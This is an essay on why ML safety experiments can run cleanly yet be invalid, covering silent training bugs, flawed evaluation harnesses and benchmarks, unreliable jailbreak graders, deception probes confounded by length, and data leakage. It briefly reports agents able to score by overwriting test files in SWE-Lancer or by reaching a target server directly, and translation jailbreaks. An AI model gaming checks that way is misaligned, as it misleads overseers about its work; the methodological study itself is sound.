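# Code that runs and experiments that are valid in machine-learning safety research

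## What automatic checks establish and what they leave open

Machine-learning safety research studies whether AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to correct them when they don't. Most of this research consists of experiments run as computer programs. A program loads a model, gives it text, records the output and summarizes it in a few numbers. A researcher then treats those numbers as evidence for a much broader claim, such as that a model lies under pressure or that a new training method makes it safer.

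Code can run without error and still produce numbers that are worthless as evidence. An experiment is valid if its result would have been different had the claim it tests been false. Running without error shows only that the computer could carry out its instructions, which is also true of an experiment that would have produced the same encouraging number whether or not the claim was true.

Every experimental science has this problem, but it has become more pressing in machine learning because of research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and write up experiments with little or no human help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how these agents often produce well-structured reports with plausible numbers but invalid methods. Researchers disagree about whether agents make such errors more common or easier to catch.

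The errors discussed here are unintentional, such as unnoticed bugs, bad designs and conclusions that go beyond the data. A model could also sabotage research deliberately, but that is a different problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, also sets sabotage aside and examines what goes wrong without it.

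### From claim to number

An experiment of this sort passes through six steps: claim, proxy, data, code, score and inference.

The claim usually comes in ordinary words, such as "this model deceives its users". Nobody can measure that directly, so the researcher picks a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. One proxy for deception is the share of answers that contradict what the model says when someone asks it plainly. Much can go wrong in choosing a proxy, before anyone writes code. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, points to two benchmarks for situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances). One consists of tasks on a Linux computer and the other largely of written questions. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both results would be reported as situational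 awareness.

The data come next, meaning the prompts, transcripts or scenarios that will yield the proxy. Researchers normally hold back part of the data as a test set and don't use it on the model or method until the end, because a score on familiar examples might reflect only memorization. Leakage defeats this precaution by giving a model or method information in testing that it would not have in the situation the claim is about. The simplest case is a training example copied into the test set. The data can also contain a confound, a second difference between the compared conditions that could produce the result by itself.

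The code then trains or prompts the model. A silent bug at this point raises no error and produces a plausible but wrong number, so it is more dangerous than a crash, which everyone sees.

An evaluation harness is the code that prompts a model, collects its outputs and turns them into a score. When the outputs are free text, the harness often uses another language model, called a judge model, to grade them. The judge's settings can greatly affect the score. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same outputs, changing only the judge and whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counted, and the share of "misaligned" answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

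A score means little alone, so researchers compare it with a baseline, the score that a simpler or untreated method gets on the same test. They may also run a control, a version of the experiment whose correct outcome they already know, to see whether the method reports that outcome. They then infer a claim from the score, and the usual mistake at this step is to claim more than the score supports. Claims about what a model does, what its behaviour causes, and why it behaves that way each need different evidence. Gupta and colleagues observe that readers often mistake a record of behaviour for an explanation of it.

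Five automatic checks are routine along the way:

- A clean exit: the program finished without reporting an error.
- Unit tests: small programs that run one piece of the code on an input with a known answer.
- A falling loss: the model's errors on its training examples shrink as training proceeds.
- A held-out score: the score on the test set.
- Agreement across seeds: the result stays about the same when the experimenter changes the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the order of the examples.

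| Step | What can go wrong | Automatic check that could catch it | What gets past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The wording is so loose that no result would count against it | None | All of it |
| Proxy | The quantity tracks something other than the safety property | None | All of it |
| Data | The method memorises its examples; leakage; a confound | Held-out score, for memorising | Leakage into the test set; a confound present in training and test data alike |
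| Code | Crashes; wrong calculations; training that never takes hold | Clean exit, unit tests, falling loss | Silent bugs where no test looks; correct code for the wrong experiment |
| Score | A lucky run; a harness that misreads answers; an erratic judge | Agreement across seeds, for luck; unit tests on the harness | Any fault that repeats on every run |
| Inference | A confound mistaken for the cause; a conclusion broader than the data | None | All of it |

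The checks are concentrated in the middle of the table, though some developers have tried to extend them towards the ends. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research agent that normally can't finish a stage of its work until the output meets conditions written in ordinary code. One condition matches every number in the drafted text against the experiment record, which should stop invented figures. Another requires the agent to state what result would falsify its hypothesis, but the code only checks that the field isn't empty, so a useless criterion would pass.

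*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, ranks kinds of verification in eight tiers, by whether passing entails truth and by how hard the check is to game. Formal proof checkers are at the top and a model's own opinion is at the bottom. Executable tests come second, but even they don't guarantee truth, since a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism. According to the survey, code that compiles is a far weaker achievement than code that reproduces a paper's numbers. Outsiders often can't reproduce a run, because only 38% of the 24 runnable systems in the survey release the necessary seeds or execution traces, although 83% release their code.

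Reproducing a result does not establish that the experiment was valid, because an invalid experiment with a fixed seed can reproduce perfectly. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which presents a tool for testing research claims, states that replaying stored evidence checks a recorded computation rather than a fresh experiment, and that a passing verdict does not certify the claim.

### An invented example: the probe and the transcript length

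The following case and its numbers are invented. A team wants to build a lie detector for a language model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which the team suspects differ when the model is deceiving someone. They collect 5,000 transcripts, half deceptive and half honest, and train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

Probes can be very simple. One kind in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the mass-mean probe, takes the average activations of the deceptive examples and subtracts the average of the honest ones:

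w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest)

For a new transcript with activations h, the probe computes wᵀh and reports deception if the result is above a threshold. The invented team uses logistic regression, which also produces a direction w, but does so by adjusting it step by step to reduce the probe's errors. They train the probe on 4,000 transcripts and test it on the other 1,000, of which it classifies 94% correctly.

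Every automatic check passes. The program exits cleanly, the unit tests succeed, and the loss falls smoothly and levels off. The held-out score is within a point of the training score, so the probe hasn't just memorised its examples. Runs with five random seeds score between 93% and 95%.

Then a colleague trains a classifier on a single number per transcript, its length, and it gets 92%. In this collection the deceptive transcripts run longer, because a lie tends to need a cover story. The colleague next gathers 400 new transcripts in pairs, one deceptive and one honest, each pair of equal length. On these the probe gets 55%, where guessing would get 50%. (The standard error with 400 transcripts is about 2.5 points, so there may be a little something left. It is no lie detector.)

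The checks all worked correctly, and the code did what its programmers intended. The test set came from the same collection as the training set and had the same difference in length, so a probe that had learned length did well on both. Changing the seed reshuffled the transcripts but left the honest ones shorter. Even if the claim were false, and the activations reflected length but not deception, the probe could still have scored about 92%, so the experiment was invalid by the definition above.

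The colleague's results also have limits. The 92% alone doesn't prove that the probe relied on length, because two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. It shows only that the original test couldn't tell them apart, and it took the matched pairs to establish that the probe relied on length. The 55% doesn't prove that the activations contain no useful sign of deception, either. Length was the easiest way to reach a low loss, so training may have missed a weaker signal. A fair search for that signal would train the probe on matched transcripts as well as test it on them.

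The length classifier takes a few lines of code and can run as automatically as any unit test once somebody has thought to check length. Somebody also has to think of vocabulary, tone, topic and anything else that differs between the two sets, and that list has no natural end.

The same problem arises in real deception research, though the measured difference sometimes remains after a control is added. *Rift* (2026) compares a statistic of a small language model's activations when the model lies and when it answers honestly, over 20 geographical facts. The lie prompts were longer, so the experimenters padded the honest ones with neutral filler to equal length. The statistic was about 1.49 times as high for lies before padding and 1.33 times as high after, and it was still higher in all 20 pairs. That is decent evidence that length is not the whole explanation. But padding controls only for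 length, and the lie prompts were still role-play instructions, so the remaining difference may reflect role-play rather than lying. Gupta and colleagues ran published deception probes on honest text that resembles deception, such as open sarcasm or an actor's recital of a deceptive line, and the probes often flagged it.

### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have terms for classifying such failures. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is strictly a property of conclusions, not of designs or methods, so "valid experiment" is shorthand for an experiment that supports the particular claim drawn from it. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems, tapping out the answers with his hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that he was responding to subtle cues from people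 about when to start and stop.

They distinguish four kinds of validity, each with a simple safety example here:

- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things really vary together, and how strongly. A training method cuts harmful answers from 6 in 100 to 4 in 100, a difference that chance could easily produce.
- Internal validity concerns whether one of them causes the other. A retrained model refuses more harmful requests, but the team also rewrote the model's standing instructions.
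- Construct validity concerns whether the things in the experiment deserve the names the researchers give them. An "honesty" test scores factual accuracy, so a model that knows more looks more honest.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, settings, treatments and measurements. A monitor catches sabotage in short scripts, and nobody has tried it on a large codebase.

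The invented probe experiment does very well on statistical conclusion validity. With 1,000 test transcripts, the standard error on the 94% result is under one percentage point, and the association between the probe's output and the "deceptive" label is clear. The experiment fails on internal validity because transcript length alone could have produced that association. It also fails on construct validity because the team calls the probe a deception detector when it mostly measures length. Held-out scores and agreement across seeds test almost entirely for statistical conclusion validity, which helps explain how an experiment can pass all these checks and still mislead.

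*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the scheme to trials of how AI access affects people's performance. It explains that a study without construct validity may show that scores rose but not that human capability did, and that researchers can't determine what AI access caused if the study lacks internal validity, though they can still describe what happened.

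Shadish and colleagues note that randomised experiments often strengthen internal validity but weaken external validity. Length matching involves a similar trade-off. It rules out length as the cause, but it uses unusually short lies and unusually long honest answers, which may not resemble what a deployed detector would meet. Researchers usually address doubts about external validity by running more experiments. Bit by Bit's *Validity*, a textbook treatment, describes a study of 300 Californian homes in which comparisons with the neighbours lowered electricity use. Later trials covered about 8.5 million households at 111 sites. The comparisons still lowered use on average, but the effect was smaller at sites that joined later, possibly because their customers cared less about the environment.

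### Why safety research is exposed

Capability claims are often easier to check. If someone claims that a model has become better at programming, they can have it write programs and run them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that capability researchers generally aim at properties they can readily measure, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals their developers intend, has no such loop, because what matters is whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to find out. They study proxies instead, such as tests of honest behaviour, probes, deliberate attempts to provoke bad conduct, and trials on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much these proxies reveal about what a deployed model would do.

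Capability and safety benchmarks differ in degree, since both are proxies. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists conditions that a score must meet before it supports a claim about a task: the learning problem has to describe the task, the data have to represent it and the metric has to reflect performance on it. A programming benchmark can fail any of these conditions, but programmers who use the model will eventually notice. For many safety properties, there is no comparable point at which the proxy is checked against the property itself.

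Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what a result implies about a model's alignment is fuzzy. Automatic checks suit crisp tasks, but even apparently crisp tasks contain small judgement calls about which behaviour to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read a transcript. In the invented example, somebody had to decide where the deceptive and honest transcripts would come from, and that decision introduced the difference in length before there was any code to test.

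## Silent bugs and faulty evaluation harnesses

Silent bugs persist because they produce plausible results. A researcher who expects a model to comply with about 10% of harmful requests will investigate a result of 400%, and probably one of 0%, but not one of 5%.

### Loss averaging under gradient accumulation

Several widely used training libraries had a bug of this kind until October 2024. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The less probability the model gives to the actual next token, the higher its loss on that token. Training software averages the loss over a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights to lower that average.

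Large batches need more memory than many researchers have. Gradient accumulation reduces the memory needed by processing several micro-batches in turn, adding up their gradients, and updating the model once at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for its Transformers library, gives the example of four micro-batches of 8 texts in place of one batch of 32. Both should give the same result.

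It wasn't, because of how the code took the average. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The faulty code averaged the two means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The correct figure is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens:

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

In the first calculation, each token in the short micro-batch is weighted by 1/20 and each token in the long one by 1/180, so a token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much when all tokens should count equally. Because training minimizes this loss, the bug changes the trained model as well as the reported loss.

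Nothing about the value 1.5 looks wrong. The program exits cleanly, the loss still falls, and runs with different seeds give similar results. Even a sensible unit test could miss the fault, because the two formulas give the same answer when the micro-batches contain equal numbers of tokens, as they often do in simple test inputs.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a researcher named Zhaofeng first noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes software for retraining language models, then reproduced it. The team kept the effective batch at 16 texts but split it into different numbers of micro-batches, from one of 16 texts to sixteen of one text each. The training loss should have been the same each time, but it was higher when there were more micro-batches.

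Unsloth traced the discrepancy to the division by token count, not to rounding error, which had been a popular explanation. When the team removed the division, the loss curves coincided. The team also compared the trained weights with those from a batch that wasn't split. Rounding alone moved the weights by 0.0068, while the faulty averaging moved them by between 0.0196 and 0.0286. Unsloth's post includes a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss. If the 90-token micro-batch above had a mean loss of 2.0 and the short one had 1.0, the faulty figure would still be 1.5, below the correct 1.9.

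Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes a fix that the company shipped within a day of hearing about the problem. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), muellerzr writes that most training frameworks had critical issues of this kind. Neither Unsloth nor Hugging Face estimated how many published results the bug had affected. The bug could easily distort a comparison between two training methods if one needed more memory and therefore ran with smaller micro-batches.

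### Chat templates and truncated answers

Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where the text begins and whose turn it is. A chat template is the code that adds those markers. If the template is wrong, the model gets input formatted differently from its training data, but it will usually answer anyway.

AI Engineer, in notes on a 2024 conference talk by Han of Unsloth, describes a silent bug that can occur with Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The template adds a marker for the start of the text, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, adds the same marker again. If this happens only in training, the model learns from examples that start with two markers but later meets prompts that start with one. Training still succeeds, but Han reports lower accuracy afterwards. In a safety evaluation, the same mismatch could change how often a model refuses,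 and a researcher might well attribute the change to the training method.

Faults in how the harness collects answers can be larger. In an invented example, a team sends a model 200 harmful requests, and the model complies with 40 of them, or 20%. But the harness cuts off every answer after 300 tokens, and its grader counts anything short of a complete set of instructions as a refusal. Thirty of the 40 harmful answers run past the limit, so the grader counts only 10 as compliant, and the team reports a compliance rate of 5%.

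The usual statistical checks would not reveal this problem. The standard error on 10 out of 200 is about 1.5 percentage points, which makes 5% look quite precise, and a second run would hit the same limit and give about the same result. Worse, if the team then tries a new safety method that only makes the model's answers longer, all 40 harmful answers could exceed the limit. The reported rate would drop to zero, and the method would look like a complete success even though the model complies exactly as often as before.

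Two remedies take little effort. The harness can record unfinished answers as a separate category, which would give 10 complied, 160 refused and 30 unfinished, so readers would know that the true compliance rate lies between 5% and 20%. Alternatively, a researcher can read a random sample of the 190 answers that the grader counted as refusals. Thirty of them are harmful answers that stop in the middle, so a sample of 20 would include at least one about 97% of the time.

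Evaluations have to set limits, and these can make a score ambiguous. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, a conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that hasn't answered by then scores zero. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reproduces the prompt that tells the model this, and the harness forces the model to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens. The limit is an openly stated rule, not a bug, but a zero can still mean either a wrong answer or no answer in time. At METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, staff check whether a model had a sufficient token budget before they finalise its score, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

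### Benchmarks that credit failure and reject success

A harness also needs a way to decide whether an answer is right. For an AI agent, which uses tools over a series of steps, this usually means checking the results of its actions, such as a changed file or a booking in a database.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks against two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that a passing result indicates success. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, and seven failed on outcome validity.

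The simplest failure was in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should recognise this and leave the booking alone, so the harness counts the task as passed if the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

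Scoring was also too lenient in several other benchmarks. KernelBench tests GPU code on random numbers but never varies the data's shape or memory layout, which inflated the rate of correct answers by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, an agent could score 100% without solving any of them by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

Errors that lower scores matter at least as much for safety, because they can hide a dangerous ability. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer use, partly on live websites. Changes to those websites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

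OpenAI has found tests that reject correct work on a large scale. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any issue they raised. They found that 59.4% of the problems had material faults:

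- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one of them and the tests cover all three.
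- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where unfair tests would collect. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the others in this exercise. What makes the figure striking is that OpenAI had built this version in 2024 to remove exactly these faults, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems. (The 2026 audit also found that the models had seen some of the problems in training.)

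OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

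The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, so a high score is weak evidence that the tests are sound. OpenAI notes that it uses such scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

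Even in mathematics, where definite answers should make grading easier, the answer key can be wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with human review to follow. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. This is roughly what one would expect, since a wrong answer key penalises every model that gets the problem right. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they made the old scores understate how good the models were at mathematics.

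### A penalty in METR's time horizons

A harness can also run every task properly and then mishandle the results. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that keeps p between 0 and 1. The program should choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026 the program also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which made its curves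 slightly too flat.

A flatter curve raises the time horizon of a strong model. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of h = 4 × 4^(1/β) hours. This is 16 hours with β = 1 and about 18.7 hours with β = 0.9, although the model did no better on any task. A flatter curve lowers the horizon of a weak model, so the penalty will also have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

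The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in either direction, so the wrong values were well within them. That makes the fault less serious, but also harder to notice from the results alone.

METR found another odd property while checking for further mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to 9 hours when METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the success curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A harness fault that broke a few easy tasks could therefore make a very capable model look even more capable.

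METR often runs these measurements to assess the risks of autonomous AI, so this is a case where a fault in code led to a published correction of a safety-relevant result. One case doesn't show how many safety papers contain similar faults that their authors haven't found or haven't announced.

### Graders that count useless answers as successes

Safety researchers test a model's defences with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. They report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak worked. Early papers often used string matching to compute it. The code searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a success.

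One paper reported 43% success against OpenAI's GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed only the beginning of an answer that looked like instructions for a bomb. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and read the answers in full. The answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the ones about bombs contained nothing anyone could act on. Truncation had made a harmless answer look dangerous, the reverse of the invented example above.

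The team then compared several automatic graders with people. Five labelers scored 1,361 answers from four models on a scale from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (fully harmful). String matching scored the answers 0.484 too high on average. Its ranking of 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it rated highest tended to be among the weaker ones. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that a jailbreak that gets past a model's safety training often also makes the model less capable, so it stops refusing but gives useless answers.

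StrongREJECT uses a judge model to decide whether the answer is a refusal and, if it isn't, to rate how specific and convincing it is. Refusals score zero. Its average error against the human scores was 0.012. The developers were testing their own grader, but a rival, HarmBench, did almost as well, at 0.013, which makes the result easier to believe.

String matching is still used to score jailbreaks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to string matching, but a judge model with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 successes. When they read one model's 50 answers, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

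Those 31 are clear errors by the string matcher. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret because the study has no human labels and the judge may also have been wrong. A third grader, a trained classifier, counted 94 of the 150 translation cases as successes. It counted none for an attack based on fictional stories, where the judge model counted 56 of 150. Because the graders disagree in both directions, no correction factor could reconcile them.

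In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026), an independent researcher, ran six graders on two existing sets of human-labelled answers, using the same judge model wherever a grader needed one. The best grader, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other.

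Agreement with human judgments can overstate how well a grader detects successful jailbreaks, though. The second set contains 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. A grader that answered "failed" every time would be right in 78% of cases. The JailbreakBench grader was right in 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the answers it labelled successes were correct detections. Mu's figures imply about 55 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 18 misses. The grader would therefore report 85 successes instead of 73, a total that is fairly close only because the false alarms and misses partly cancel. An attack that produced more of one kind of error than the other could get a very misleading score.

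Mu's study also has limits. Both datasets are in English and fairly small, and each came from a team that had developed one of the six graders. JADES did best on both, so being tested on its own team's data can't fully explain its lead.

### What a unit test could catch and what needs a reader

Most of the faults in calculation would have yielded to a short test, had anyone written the right one.

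| Fault | A test that would catch it | What it takes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the means of micro-batches | Put texts of unequal length through as one batch and as two, and require the same loss | Two full training runs that ought to match |
| A doubled start marker | Count the markers in the final input | Reading the exact text the model receives |
| Unfinished answers counted as refusals | Give the grader half an answer and require the label "unfinished" | Reading a sample of refusals |
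| An unwanted penalty in a fitted curve | Simulate results from a known time horizon and require the program to recover it | Rereading the statistical code |
| Credit for doing nothing | Run an agent that does nothing and require a score of zero | Reading the transcripts of agents that passed |
| Tests stricter than the task description | None that is simple | An engineer who reads the description and the tests together |
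| A wrong answer key | None that is simple | Someone who can solve the problem |
| Useless answers counted as successes | Known useless answers, for the kinds somebody has already seen | Reading answers in full |

Even the tests in the upper rows need careful design. The simulated results for the curve should cover about as many tasks as the real suite, because with far more data the penalty would hardly affect the fit and the test would pass anyway. Unit tests generally catch only the errors their author imagined. For example, nobody would have written a test for answers that translate the question back into English before someone had read a few such answers.

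Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to examine odd results in pilot runs. If agents fail at easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only at hard ones, there may be a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, the team became suspicious because agents kept passing one type of attack. They found that agents could reach the target server directly over the internal network without an attack. After they closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

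Some newer projects build such checks in from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models, follows Zhu and colleagues' checklist. The agent being tested never sees the test set, and a separate evaluation agent computes the score with standard code, so the tested agent can't grade its own work. Another agent inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the project compared that agent's verdicts with human judgement.

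### Scanning code for faults of method

Linters are tools that scan code for likely mistakes without running it. Ordinary linters look for programming faults, such as an unused variable. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a linter that looks for faults in scientific method. For example, it found a published speech-synthesis program that lets the user set a random seed but never passes the seed to the code that splits the data. Someone who reran the experiment with the same seed would get a different split and not know why.

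A large language model writes the tool's 66 checks in advance. Each check is a question about one type of fault, with examples of code that has the fault and code that doesn't. A small model on the researcher's own computer then checks each file against every question, which takes one to two and a half minutes per file.

How well it works depends heavily on the test:

| Test material | Who judged the findings | Share of warnings that were right | Share of faults found |
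|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated programs with 148 planted bugs | Language model | 58% | 85% |
| Public notebooks, for one kind of leakage in data preparation | Human labels | 65% | 100% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to refine the checks | Language model | 62% | Unknown |
| Code from 35 other papers | Language model | 54% | Unknown |

The tool was 97.7% accurate on the examples written for its own checks, but nearly half of its warnings about the last group of papers did not hold up. Its most serious warnings were the least reliable. In the first group of papers, only 5 of the 21 warnings it rated critical, such as those about leakage, held up. On the human-labelled notebooks, it found every case of one kind of leakage, 18% of another and none of a third.

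Samsonau reports at least one confirmed problem in 24 of the 32 papers in the first group that had suitable files. Another language model confirmed the problems, and many of them concern speed or portability and would not change a result, so the count does not mean that three-quarters of the papers are wrong.

A tool like this is still worth running, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check and catching a real bug may save a paper. But it examines only code, one file at a time. The gradient accumulation fault was in the library, so a scan of a researcher's own script would have missed it. A scan would also miss a wrong answer key or a model that was translating questions back into English, because neither would show up in the script.

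## Leakage and confounded designs in correct code

An experiment can fail even when its code is correct. In the invented lie-detector study, the code did what the team intended, but the probe still measured transcript length. Leakage is the best-documented failure of this kind because researchers in medicine, political science and many other fields have looked for it in their own fields' published work.

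### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had adopted machine learning. Every review had found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers.

A higher figure of 329 papers, still cited, comes from their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, though Samsonau attributes it to the 2023 article. Stricter counting probably explains the drop. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review as affected, while Kapoor and Narayanan's running online list includes only 16 and 22. By May 2024 that list had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

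These totals don't give an error rate, because they include only fields where someone looked for errors. The results of individual reviews vary widely, with one in law finding problems in 156 of 171 papers and one in neuroimaging in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They also leave out research on machine-learning methods, which includes much of safety research, but their classification applies well to it. The safety examples in this table are invented.

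| Kind of leakage | How it could happen in a safety experiment |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team scores a probe on the transcripts that trained it |
| Preparing training and test data together | A team copies its few deceptive transcripts to balance the classes, then splits the data, so copies land on both sides |
| Choosing features with the test data included | A team uses all its transcripts to find the activations that best separate lies from truth |
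| Duplicates | The same jailbreak prompt appears in training and test data |
| Illegitimate features | A lie detector can read the instruction that told the model to lie |
| Training on the future | A jailbreak filter trains on this year's attacks and faces last year's in the test |
| Related examples on both sides | Transcripts from one scenario appear in training and test data |
| An unrepresentative test set | A team drops every transcript on which its labelers disagreed |

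The last row stretches the usual meaning of leakage, since no information passes from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a score that overstates how well the model would do on the cases the claim is about. They cite a study of autism prediction that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study examined four papers on predicting civil wars, all from leading political science journals. Each reported that complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage that nobody could have found by reading the papers. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two reused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in improperly, and one used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected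 the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

### How much leakage adds to a score

Leakage can account for anywhere from none to nearly all of a model's measured performance. Some of the largest effects occur in medical data with many examples from each patient.

In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) screened 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers usually cut each recording into pieces a few seconds long. If they divide the pieces at random, pieces from the same person end up in both the training and test sets. A model can then label the test pieces by recognising people whose diagnoses it saw in training.

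The articles contained 119 evaluations. Racz and Csukly found leakage in 74 and none in 25, and the other 20 descriptions were too vague to judge. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. But six of the papers tested the same data with and without leakage, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when each person's data stayed on one side of the train-test split.

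Racz and Csukly then ran their own comparisons on three public datasets. In one, with 14 patients and 14 healthy people, the score of a classifier built from decision trees fell from 97.5% to 64.7%. On another dataset, a neural network's score fell by only 4 points, which could have been chance.

Other reviews of brain imaging differ on how common the problem is. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible reporting, while *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as low risk. The second review relied on the studies' own descriptions of their methods, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that errors tend not to show in such descriptions.

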